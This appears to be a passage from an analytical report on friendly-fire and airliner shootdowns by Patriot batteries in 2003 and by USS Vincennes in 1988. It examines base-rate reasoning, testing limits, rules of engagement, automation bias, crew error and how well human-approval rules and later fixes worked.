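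When a missile could kill far more people than a mistaken shot, firing can be the less deadly choice even if only 18 percent of alarms are real. But crews that fired at every alarm in those conditions would shoot down about 41 friendly aircraft in a month. Quickly checking each target's speed could save most of them. In the raid, the same check would almost always confirm the alarm and use up time the crew needed for the next missile. How much checking a crew should do therefore depends on the traffic as well as the weapon.

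### How much testing would have ruled out the error

Suppose a weapon makes a certain error with probability *r* in each encounter. The chance of *n* encounters without the error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*. So after *n* encounters without the error, one can be 95 percent confident that *r* is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

To exclude a rate of 8 mistaken shots in 10 million encounters, the Army would have needed about 3.7 million encounters without a mistaken shot. Counted by sortie, the rate is two in 41,000, and the Army would have needed 61,500 error-free sorties. Both totals represent the same amount of flying, one and a half times as much as in the whole war, or 45 days at the war's pace. Nobody knows how many batteries saw each flight, but the amount of flying required does not depend on that number.

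No army could run such a test. Repeating one easy flight 61,500 times would not satisfy the rule either, because the trials have to be independent and resemble the flights the weapon will meet in war. A better method is to look for the conditions in which the error is common. A test team could reproduce the Tornado's approach by having jets descend towards a battery with their transponders off. If the system displayed a missile symbol for at least one such descent in ten, about 30 flights would be enough to find the error. Hawley writes that Patriot's operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks before the war.

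The positions of the batteries also affected how often they met such flights. The Tornado followed the published procedures for returning to its base, but the Ministry of Defence said it might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriots were and how far their missiles could reach. Planners could not have cut the number of coalition sorties much, but they could have routed fewer of them along paths that looked like an attack on a battery.

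### Airliners over the Gulf

In 1988 eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf, twelve of them in the south and around the Strait of Hormuz, according to the US Department of Defense. The Omani control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July, about 250 a day. That week was after the shootdown, and traffic may have been different before it, but the Gulf was plainly busy. Bandar Abbas was the only active airport in the southern Gulf that Iran's air force shared with airlines, so taking off from there did not show that an aircraft was military.

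Between 2 June and 2 July, American crews challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. If traffic matched the July count, nearly 8,000 commercial flights passed through the Omani centre during the same period. The crews correctly left almost all of them alone.

They could do this because most airliners flew high and did not come from Iran, which made them easy to recognise. Flight 655 was low and had just left an Iranian airfield, so the thousands of harmless encounters were weak evidence of how a crew would handle it. The challenges may also have misled crews. An aircraft that a crew had reason to challenge was more than 60 times as likely to be Iranian and military as to be an airliner. Crews with that experience would naturally expect the next aircraft they challenged to be military, though Fogarty did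 not draw this conclusion.

Pilots could be in danger when they obeyed a warship, as well as when they did not answer. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly called British Airways Flight 147 as it was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered and turned as instructed, which brought him close to colliding with another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised.

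The Vincennes's crew had little chance to get used to Flight 655. It ran on Sundays and Tuesdays, and the ship was scheduled to patrol west of the strait on only four of those days before 3 July. Rogers had seen airliners keep exactly to the centre of their routes, so he thought it suspicious that this one was three or four miles off the centre line, although the corridor extended ten miles on either side.

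How likely an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was to be an airliner depends on which flights one counts. The timetable for 3 July listed ten departures under six flight numbers, so there were probably six airliners. Iranian fighters flew 25 patrols from the airfield between 2 and 15 June, or nearly two a day, and F-14s flew one patrol on each of the eight days before the shootdown. If the earlier patrols continued at the same pace alongside the F-14 flights, there were about three a day by July, and airliners would have outnumbered patrols by two to one among all departures. But Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave the country. If all the patrols went out over the Gulf, they would have outnumbered it by three to one even on a day when it flew.

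The timetable was a better guide than either ratio. At three patrols a day, the chance of one taking off in any particular ten minutes is about 2 percent. If the fighting made that ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 20 percent. This is a generous estimate, since only eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas during the whole battle on 18 April. An airliner already 27 minutes late might easily have had a 25 percent chance of leaving in the same ten minutes. On those assumptions, and before any other evidence, a new track was about as likely to be the airliner as a fighter.

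### "Unknown assumed enemy"

An order from May 1988 required crews in the American task force to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", rather than weigh the odds that it was hostile. The order came about four weeks after the April battle, in which the cruiser USS Wainwright fired at an Iranian F-4 that ignored warnings and kept approaching.

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes's crew applied the label to at least three aircraft: an Iranian P-3 patrol plane, whose crew answered the ship's challenge and promised to stay away; Flight 655; and a C-130 transport that took off just as the ship was firing. None of them attacked. The label depended only on where a track began, so it gave the crew no further information about the aircraft, but it meant they were to presume the aircraft was hostile.

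The label did not authorise anyone to fire. The rules of engagement required a captain to identify an aircraft positively before engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. In practice, the exception for hostile intent mattered more than the rule. Admiral Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came.

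It is hard to see how an airliner could have proved it was harmless. The task force's orders called suicide attack the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. Fogarty likewise wrote that commanders could not disregard an aircraft just for flying a commercial route and sending a civil code. By Bayes' rule, if an attacker is as likely as an airliner to look like an airliner, looking like one is not evidence either way. A crew who took the orders' warning literally would therefore have had to ignore most of the signs that Flight 655 was harmless.

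Many airliners would have shown the same signs of hostile intent. Flight 655 was heading for the Vincennes, but the ship was about a mile from the centre of the airway, so any airliner that kept to its route would have flown almost straight at it. The aircraft did not answer on the military distress channel. The task force's own briefing had told newly arrived ships that on that channel "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so the crew could not use silence there to tell a fighter from an airliner. Silence on the civil channel was better evidence, though still weak if the pilot was too busy to listen.

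In August 1988 General Crist wrote that he would have the order to label "all" tracks from Iran corrected, along with the criteria for labelling an aircraft as commercial. The public version of his endorsement does not give the new wording, and censors removed most of the criteria from it. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, which is compatible with Crist's position because the labelling order was a separate document. If Crowe was right that "assumed hostile" would have been enough without the F-14 report, the order contributed more to the shootdown than the stray military code did, and correcting it was one of the most important changes the Navy could make.

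### Patriot's self-defence rules

Patriot crews in 2003 had no standing order to assume that unknown aircraft were hostile. They could shoot down a friendly jet only if it appeared on their screens as a missile. The self-defence rules then allowed even an isolated battery to fire.

The crew that shot down the Tornado complied with those rules. The RAF board found the rules "not robust enough" to stop a friendly aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile and then engaged. Rules of engagement cannot control how the computer classifies an aircraft, but they can require a further step before the crew fires, such as getting a second unit's opinion or tracking the target for a few more seconds. The Ministry of Defence's summary mentions no such requirement.

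Because the alarm was sufficient grounds to launch, the programmers who chose the classification criteria had in effect also chosen the threshold for firing. Very broad criteria would be sensible for an alarm that only made a crew look more closely, but they were much less sensible for this one. Whoever wrote the self-defence rules needed to know how often the alarm would be false in the traffic the batteries would face, and nothing published suggests anyone had worked this out.

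### The case of USS Stark

American captains in the Gulf had good reason to treat aircraft as suspicious by default. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 of its crew and wounding 21, according to Hunt and Arevalo (2022). Iraq was not an enemy of the United States and apologised for the attack, calling it a mistake.

The Stark's crew had made the opposite assumption to the Vincennes's. According to the investigation by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form, they expected the jet to pass harmlessly and prepared to collect data for a routine report on it. When it was 43 miles away, an operator asked to send a radio warning, and the officer in charge told him, "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed for another two minutes. By the time the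 crew sent their first warning, the first missile was already in the air. The weapons control officer's seat was empty, the close-in gun was on standby, and the ship did not fire.

Experience had encouraged the crew to relax. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi jets had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American. American radar aircraft crews called these flights "strike support general" rather than hostile. By the rule of three, 330 missions without an attack on an American ship excluded only a risk above about 1 in 110 per mission. Most of the missions probably came nowhere near an American ship, so the evidence of safety was even weaker.

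The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer and that both would leave the service. Other captains could see what might happen to an officer who waited too long. Fogarty listed the Stark among the factors in Rogers's decision to fire.

Still, the Stark's crew had permission to defend themselves. The orders in force that night included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," which was also in Rogers's orders a year later. After the attack, commanders made it clearer that a ship need not wait to be shot at, but Sharp found that the earlier rules had been sufficient. A hostile label might have made the Stark's crew more alert, but they could also have been alert without one if they had kept their weapons stations staffed and sent the warning when the operator first asked.

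A hostile default is also more dangerous where there are airliners. By the same calculation as for Patriot, if an attack would kill 37 people and a mistaken shot would kill 290, firing is expected to kill fewer people than holding fire only when the chance of an attack is above 89 percent. Even if an attack would also kill 290, it would have to be more likely than not for firing to be the less deadly choice. This calculation gives every life equal weight, but the rules of engagement made defending his ship a captain's primary responsibility. That may be a reasonable duty in the open ocean, but near an airport it makes passengers' safety depend on whether he recognises their aircraft.

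Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew radioed the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. They could prepare in these ways without deciding whether the jet was hostile, and it never turned towards them.

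This approach protects a ship at little risk to anyone else, but it works less well with airliners. If an aircraft did not reply, the Navy's orders called for further steps such as locking on with fire-control radar, flashing lights and firing flares. Fighters carry equipment that warns the pilot of a radar lock. Airliners normally do not, and Fogarty's report noted that ships' crews should expect no reaction from them. A crew could therefore give several of the prescribed warnings, get no response, and become more certain that the aircraft was hostile, even though its pilot could not have known about the warnings.

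## The crew as the assumed safeguard

Patriot and Aegis both relied on people to catch mistakes. A Patriot crew could refuse or stop an engagement, and on the Vincennes no missile left the ship until the captain turned a key. The Army knew from its own tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. It assumed that operators would make up for this, but according to Hawley, nobody ever tested whether they could.

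### Hawley's account of the Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the boards of inquiry's documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

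Other investigators had already gone through the shootdowns step by step. Vane wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, so Hawley began with decisions made years before the war.

Engineers had automated much of Patriot's work and expected operators to "take care of" whatever the system could not handle. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train operators for them. Nor did they work out how reliable the computer and crew would be together. Hawley described automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could affect the computer's logic during an engagement.

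Operational tests had revealed classification errors that software upgrades did not fully correct, and neither the crews' training nor their procedures reflected what the testers had learned. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its users adopted a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

The Army taught crews to fight an air battle as a routine to master, much as it taught them to set up the equipment. Units assessed crews on the same routines, so a crew could score well and believe it was ready for combat. An Army board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats, without focusing on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms.

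The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the batteries' control stations and in the battalion centres that directed them. Soldiers need several years to become expert on Patriot, but routine postings moved them on before then. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991.

Hawley called the result automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output and acting on it without checking it properly. He put little of the blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

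His account of the state of the Patriot force is convincing, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed. He had read the classified reports, but he had also distrusted automatic mode for years, and their findings matched what he expected. Nobody tested whether better-trained crews would have held fire on the same tracks. The closest comparison is Alpha Battery, which did not fire on the second F/A-18, but its crew had more time and presumably much the same training as the others.

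The project's name is also slightly misleading, because a lapse of vigilance usually means missing a rare signal. These crews noticed the missile symbols promptly but failed to doubt them. Greater alertness would not have helped unless they had also had a reason to question what the screen showed.

### Ten seconds or a minute

Published accounts disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Hawley put it at less than 10 seconds, while the RAF board put it at about a minute. The Cove also gives about a minute, and adds that three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction.

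None of these accounts defines the interval precisely, so the difference cannot be resolved. The figures may refer to different intervals. The three minutes could be the whole time that the computer treated the jet as a missile, the minute could be how long the crew believed they had before it hit them, and the 10 seconds could be the time for the final decision to launch. Hawley's figure could also be a mistake, because he gave it as an example of Patriot's short decision times against ballistic missiles, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The three minutes are also hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's account, in which the interceptor hit just after the descent began.

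The choice of figure affects how much of Hawley's explanation applies to the Tornado. With less than 10 seconds, the shortest time Bertuccelli allowed for checking a target, even experts could have done little but react. Better training would then probably not have saved the aircraft, and most of the fault would lie with the classification criteria and the self-defence rules. With a minute, a crew taught to expect false alarms could have watched the track for another 20 or 30 seconds. The longer interval would also have given the computer a much better chance to reclassify the jet, which at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in 10 seconds and 15 kilometres in a minute.

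According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. If the battery's radar was tracking both aircraft, a crew who looked beyond the one symbol might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly jet.

General Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from the first detection of Flight 655 to Captain Rogers's decision to fire, but he thought Rogers's real time to decide was less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. By that measure, Rogers had about as long as the RAF board said the Patriot crew had.

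### The descent that did not happen

Rogers's crew gave him correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, when the tactical information coordinator began wrongly reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key 20 seconds later.

The coordinator was afraid the gunboats were making the officers forget the aircraft, so he repeated his reports in every gap on the ship's internal command circuit. By the end he was reportedly yelling. According to the US Department of Defense, he described an aircraft descending 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up as it came straight at the ship. At Flight 655's actual speed, that would have been a dive of more than 6,000 feet a minute. The airliner was actually climbing, gaining nearly 300 feet per mile between 16 and 12 miles from the ship.

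The coordinator's own small screen would have shown the climb. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his screen either. He explained in his testimony, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." He had worked with these sailors before and thought them reliable. Rogers had great confidence in the adviser, who had served on the ship for five years. Several people stood between the radar and the firing key, but the last ones to act relied on the same spoken report.

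Crist concluded that Rogers had unintentionally removed a double check when he reassigned his air-defence officers for the Persian Gulf. Rogers moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as his adviser. That officer's replacement as coordinator of the ship's air defence had qualified only through on-the-job training. The adviser also had to talk to the task force commander by radio, which left him less able to judge the aircraft for himself. The new coordinator became largely a console operator, and the sailor who reported the descent thought he was weak and took the lead in his place. Crist did not think Rogers could have foreseen the problem, since the crew had practised the arrangement in May.

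Rogers also used a method called command by negation, in which subordinates go ahead unless the commander overrules them. Patriot's automatic mode gave its crews a similar role, with a computer in the subordinate's place. In both cases, the person in charge needs a reason to object. Rogers still had to order the launch himself, but his screen was set to show the gunboats, so he had no information of his own to check what he was hearing.

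Admiral Crowe thought it impossible to double-check every piece of data during combat. But he wanted the senior air-warfare officers to confirm important reports, such as a report that an aircraft was descending, especially when the report arrived just as the captain was about to fire. This safeguard would have been practical because it needed only a glance at a screen.

### Scenario fulfilment

The crew's testimony differed so much from the ship's tapes that Admiral Fogarty asked for medical advice. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Fogarty asked them whether the situation had affected the crew's ability to perceive the data and pass it on.

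The resulting explanation was scenario fulfilment, in which people misperceive data to fit a situation they already believe in. The coordinator was certain that an Iranian F-14 was flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings. An attacking fighter might well dive, so on this theory he unconsciously rejected the figures that showed a climb. Fogarty relied heavily on the medical team's conclusions, but wrote only that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

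The direction of the mistakes supports this. The wrong heights the crew remembered from the last minute were below the true ones, whereas random misreadings would have been too high about as often as too low. Several crew members also remembered the aircraft as faster than it was. Both errors made it look more like an attacker. Sailors on the Sides, who had also heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, remembered it climbing through 9,000 to 11,000 feet. However, they were under much less pressure, so comparing the two crews cannot separate the effects of expectation and stress.

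Fogarty also suggested two simpler explanations. The coordinator might have called out only the aircraft's range, which listeners took for its altitude, or he might have mixed up the two figures on his screen. The numbers fit this kind of confusion well. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was also at about 12,000 feet. After that, anyone who took "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet would have heard a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist recorded. The coordinator's memory fits too, since he recalled the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 11 miles away and at 10,000 feet at 10 miles, although by then it was close to 13,000 feet.

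Such a mix-up does not explain why others remembered heights of 7,000 or 8,000 feet. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was unsure whether they had reached that conclusion independently. A recording might have shown what the coordinator said. The ship was taping its main radio circuits, but the investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one he used.

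Dotterway argued that stress mattered less than the investigators thought. She put more weight on the lack of negative feedback, meaning information that returns to a system and corrects its errors. She believed the wrong figures arose because the crew had confused the airliner with an A-6 attack jet. That explanation is doubtful, but her point about feedback holds without it, because the correct height was available and nobody used it to correct the report.

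Scenario fulfilment explains why people accepted the report of a descent better than it explains why the coordinator first made it. The adviser had read the warnings about the Fourth of July weekend, knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and thought that an Iranian patrol plane might be guiding the attack, so a descent seemed plausible to him. But the theory is hard to disprove, because almost any mistake that makes a target look more dangerous can count in its favour.

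Fogarty recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on the crews of such complex ships, and Crist wanted battle simulations to include the effects of overload on people. In the 1990s the Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Researchers who interviewed officers about real incidents found that they seldom compared courses of action. More often they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. This is fast and usually works, but it makes a mistaken first judgement more dangerous. The programme developed team training and experimental displays that plotted a track's height over time and listed evidence against a hostile identification as well as for it.

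### What a human approval rule can prevent

The Patriot crews believed their computer when it was wrong. The Vincennes's crew had correct data from their computer but believed one another instead.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown of Flight 655 as algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice in favour of one's own judgement. It claims that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. Crowe's account contradicts that claim, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It held the correct height and a civil transponder code, but it gave the crew no identification to reject. The adviser did not reject the height either, because he never looked at it. The crew also trusted some of their equipment too much, since the F-14 label came from a stray code on an electronic indicator.

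A common proposal for automated weapons is to require a person to approve every shot. People took the last step in all three cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, an officer had the launchers readied before White was killed, and Rogers turned a key after his commander agreed.

The rule would have made the most difference in White's case. By Hawley's account, the tactical director meant only to prepare. With a separate approval step, he would at least have known that he was about to shoot, and someone would have had a few more seconds to check the target's speed.

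The Tornado's safety depended on how the Patriot crew used their power to approve launches. If a computer raises *A* false alarms and the crew approve a share *a* of them, there will be *aA* mistaken launches. An error rate of one flight in 1,000 would have produced 41 false alarms in 2003. A crew who approved 90 percent of them would have fired at 37 friendly aircraft, and a crew who approved 10 percent would have fired at four, though both would have complied with the rule requiring crew approval.

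Crews can also start an engagement on their own judgement. If they do this mistakenly *B* times, the total is *aA* + *B*, and requiring them to approve the computer's proposals does not reduce *B*. The Vincennes's computer did not propose attacking Flight 655, so that shootdown counts only towards *B*. A useful check in that case would have prompted someone to question the crew's report when it conflicted with the measured height.

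The remedies can conflict. Crews who over-trust a computer need to know when it is likely to be wrong and need evidence independent of its classification, whereas crews who rely on one another's word need to check the computer's measurements more often. Training crews to distrust the computer in general might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made the Vincennes's crew even less likely to check the aircraft's altitude. Crews need to know which outputs are measurements, which are guesses, and how often each is wrong.

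American air and missile defences must operate under "positive human control". Hawley wrote that nobody had clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Hawley was also pessimistic about well-trained crews. People find it hard to stay watchful when nothing unusual happens for hours, and they take time to understand a situation that a computer has been handling. They also lose skills they rarely use. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are hard to train for. He described current systems as in a "dangerous middle ground", not reliable enough to run unsupervised but too demanding for people to supervise well.

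Even so, he did not want to abolish automatic operation. A large missile attack could overwhelm a crew who had to approve every shot, and some missiles would get through while they were deciding. Requiring approval in all conditions would therefore make Patriot less effective in the attacks where automation is most needed.

### Mistakes that crews prevented

A good objection is that these cases are a biased sample. Shooting down the wrong aircraft leads to an investigation, but when a crew correctly dismisses a false alarm, often nobody records it. Crews may therefore have prevented many more errors than they let through.

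The scattered reports from 2003 suggest that crews prevented some mistaken firings. Alpha Battery's officers held fire at the second F/A-18, Echo Battery's crew ignored fifteen supposed missiles the next day, and soldiers at Camp Virginia stopped short of firing at a Navy jet. If all these tracks were false, crews held fire at 17 and fired at two, so they caught nearly nine in ten. But the fifteen appeared on one screen at the same time, and if they count as a single decision, crews were right in three cases out of five. Neither figure fairly estimates how well crews performed, because nobody knows how many other false alarms there were.

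The crews succeeded when they had extra time or a specific reason for doubt, and the Army's training had not given them such a reason. The soldiers at Camp Virginia needed a warning from the manufacturer's employee, Alpha's officers had extra time, and Echo's crew had already stopped trusting their display. That distrust could also have been dangerous, since the crew might have ignored a real missile among the fifteen.

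Human judgement also delayed the attack on Flight 655. A machine set to fire at 20 miles would have fired at that range, but Rogers held off for more than a minute. Commander Carlson, on the Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless to his ship.

This is a strong argument for keeping people in the decision, but a much weaker one for relying on them as the main protection against errors that engineers already know about. To find out how much protection crews provide, an army would have to record the alarms they reject as well as the shots they fire.

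### Recent experiments

Two recent studies tested how soldiers and cadets respond to automated advice about targets, and neither found the uncritical trust that Hawley described. For the first, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

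Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

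The result does not transfer easily to air defence. An officer who turns down a planned strike usually loses a target, whereas a Patriot crew believed that holding fire might get people killed, perhaps including themselves. Approving fewer strikes also does not necessarily mean judging them better, because a person may be rejecting good advice along with bad.

Explanations have a similar limit. An explanation of why Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile could have listed its descent, its heading and the missing IFF reply. Every item would have been true, but the explanation might have made the crew more confident in the wrong classification.

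In a May 2025 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target in a hypothetical military scenario. They could revise their answer after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which let the researchers measure both excessive trust in the algorithm and excessive distrust of it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

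This gives some support to Hawley's belief in training, but the researchers could not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of the 529 invited, and they differed from the public in more than their military education. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce the boredom of a long watch or the habits that form when a system is nearly always right.

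Those habits may matter a great deal, because Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for air defence, Patriot's success against real missiles made its rare mistakes harder for crews to catch. An experiment closer to the conditions of 2003 would give operators many hours of correct warnings, then a false one with a minute or less to decide.

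## Warnings before the shootdowns and repairs after them

Before the 2003 war, the US Army knew that Patriot misclassified some tracks and that Mode 4 identification was unreliable, yet it relied on crews to catch the errors without testing whether they could. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defence units tried to tell friend from foe. He said that solving them "clearly was not a priority" for the developers.

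### How the Army lost track of its own findings

In 2006, while the Army was testing an upgrade to Patriot, the official who represented the system's users asked Hawley's team how specialists in human performance had missed so much in twenty years of work on the system. The team went back through assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s onwards.

The early assessors had looked mainly at controls, displays and symbols, and had asked experienced users for their opinions. They kept to these methods as Patriot became more automated. Test results already showed some of the human errors that later contributed to the shootdowns. Officials usually dismissed these errors as isolated training problems that the Army could fix later, but in most cases the Army never fixed them.

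Hawley's team also found no mention of Flight 655 in these documents, although specialists in human error had discussed the shootdown widely and Patriot worked in many of the same ways as the system aboard the Vincennes. The people assessing Patriot apparently made no use of a detailed public account of how an air defence crew could go wrong.

The Army's rules for correcting faults made it easy for findings about crews to go unaddressed. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. When a test revealed poor training or bad procedures, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. Hawley described the rules as they stood in 2006. If they were similar before the war, calling an error a training problem removed it from the only process that required a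 correction.

Relying on crews to catch false alarms also demanded more of them than it seemed to. If one friendly flight in 1,000 had produced a false alarm, crews would have had to reject about 98 percent of the resulting 41 alarms to keep the expected number of mistaken shootdowns below one, often with a minute or less for each. If the Army had written down a required rejection rate like this, it could have tested in a simulator whether crews came close to it.

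This evidence does not show that the Army foresaw the two shootdowns. Hawley's summary of the tests gives no flight paths or error rates, so an officer who knew of the findings might still not have expected trouble from a jet descending towards its own base. The suspected power failure in the Tornado's IFF seems to have been a surprise. Hawley knew that the specialists' reports never discussed the problems, but he could not be certain that the specialists had overlooked them altogether.

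### From aircraft to missiles, one upgrade at a time

According to Hawley, Patriot's developers were wrong to expect automation to remove many of the human errors that had troubled older air defence systems, or to reduce the training that crews needed.

The first version of Patriot was only a step beyond Hawk, the missile system it replaced, and soldiers controlled much of it by hand. The Army then added software to deal with ballistic missiles and other new threats. Over successive upgrades, the crew's work gradually became supervisory control, in which a machine does the job and a person watches and may intervene. The assessments of later upgrades differed little from the early ones, so Patriot could pass each test while its crews' training fell further behind what their job required.

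Patriot had no role against aircraft in 2003, but its computer still had to classify them, and its crews still had to recognise a friendly jet to leave it alone. They probably got less practice at this than crews whose job was to fight aircraft.

Hawley doubted that the Army could easily undo this. He compared Patriot with an automated air traffic control system that the Federal Aviation Administration abandoned in the 1990s after spending more than $3.5 billion. Controllers had been reluctant to accept that system, and tests suggested it might not be reliable enough to use. The agency could stop before it depended on the system, but the Army already depended on Patriot and had no comparable replacement.

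### The Vincennes's hurried deployment

The Vincennes also went to the Gulf with little preparation. On 14 April 1988 an Iranian mine badly damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. Six days later the Navy pulled the Vincennes out of a fleet exercise in the Pacific, and it left soon afterwards. Because of the hurry, its crew missed exercises designed for ships going to the Gulf. They practised on the way instead, relying mainly on Mode 4.

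It is hard to say how much this mattered. The crew had the airline timetable and the task force's briefing, but too little practice in using them while an unidentified aircraft approached during a fight. Exercises might have provided that practice, but only if the organisers had included airliners among the simulated attackers.

A warning also came from the Gulf itself. Twenty-five days before the shootdown, the British Airways flight nearly had a collision at Dubai after a radio challenge from the USS Halyburton. After Dubai's controllers protested, people well beyond the ship knew that the Navy and civil controllers were interfering with each other's work, but the warships still had no arrangement for coordinating with controllers on 3 July.

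The danger near Dubai, however, came from a radio challenge rather than a missile. Officers could have concluded that they should call airliners less often, which would not have helped the Vincennes recognise one. The attack on the Stark a year earlier was far more violent, and captains learned from it to defend themselves more quickly.

After the shootdown, senior officers proposed changes to the IFF range gate, the captain's displays, crew training and the order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

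The order was the easiest of these to change, but its new wording is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether crews still had to assume at first that an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was hostile. One of the experimental displays of the 1990s plotted a track's height over time, and anyone who looked at it would have seen at once that the report of a descent was false. Making the range gate follow the selected aircraft would remove one way of attaching a stray IFF code to an airliner. It would not help a crew whose IFF had stopped displaying replies, as happened on another Aegis cruiser in 2024.

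### Patriot's new software and coordination centre

In the summer of 2003, the Army's lessons-learned briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive. Switching to manual was quick and cheap, but it could not correct the computer's classifications or make crews better at checking them.

In October 2004 Hawley's team advised the Army to redesign Patriot's controls so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and to train more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and training scenarios with events the crews had not been briefed on. It called for a fix to Mode 4 and for safe return corridors to protect friendly aircraft on their way home.

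A corridor can protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, but only if air defence crews know where the corridor is and give weight to an aircraft's being inside it. Flight 655 was inside its air corridor when the Vincennes shot it down, and the Tornado was following published procedures for returning to base.

The Army put many of its corrections into a software upgrade called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). During the upgrade's operational test, the Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post. It had come to accept that "two people inside a van" could no longer manage an air battle alone, so the centre would give the orders to fire if the trial succeeded. Hawley likened the centre to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser.

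That comparison should have lowered expectations, because neither the Vincennes's combat information center nor the battalion's command centre in White's case caught the error. A larger team can spot more errors, but its members can also convince one another of something false. Hawley thought the new centre would have to show that it led to better decisions and could make them in time.

The crews trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and completed the planned events, but did not reach the required standard. Hawley wrote that during the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. He did not give the number of mistaken shots, none of which harmed anyone.

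The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, gave a more favourable account. According to its *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the PDB-6 test included three flight tests in which Patriot intercepted ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target. Both accounts can be true, because these flight tests show whether Patriot can hit a real threat, which it had already done in 2003. They give almost no information about how often the system would fire at a friendly aircraft.

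In the test, upgraded equipment and crews trained in the Army's usual way still made the kind of mistake that had killed three airmen. The mistaken shots did not prove that the new software had failed. As Hawley pointed out, poorly prepared crews can make a good system look bad, and a test cannot separate their errors from the equipment's when nobody knows how capable the crews are. He also saw organisers rewrite test events to work around the crews' weaknesses, so the results may have been too favourable.

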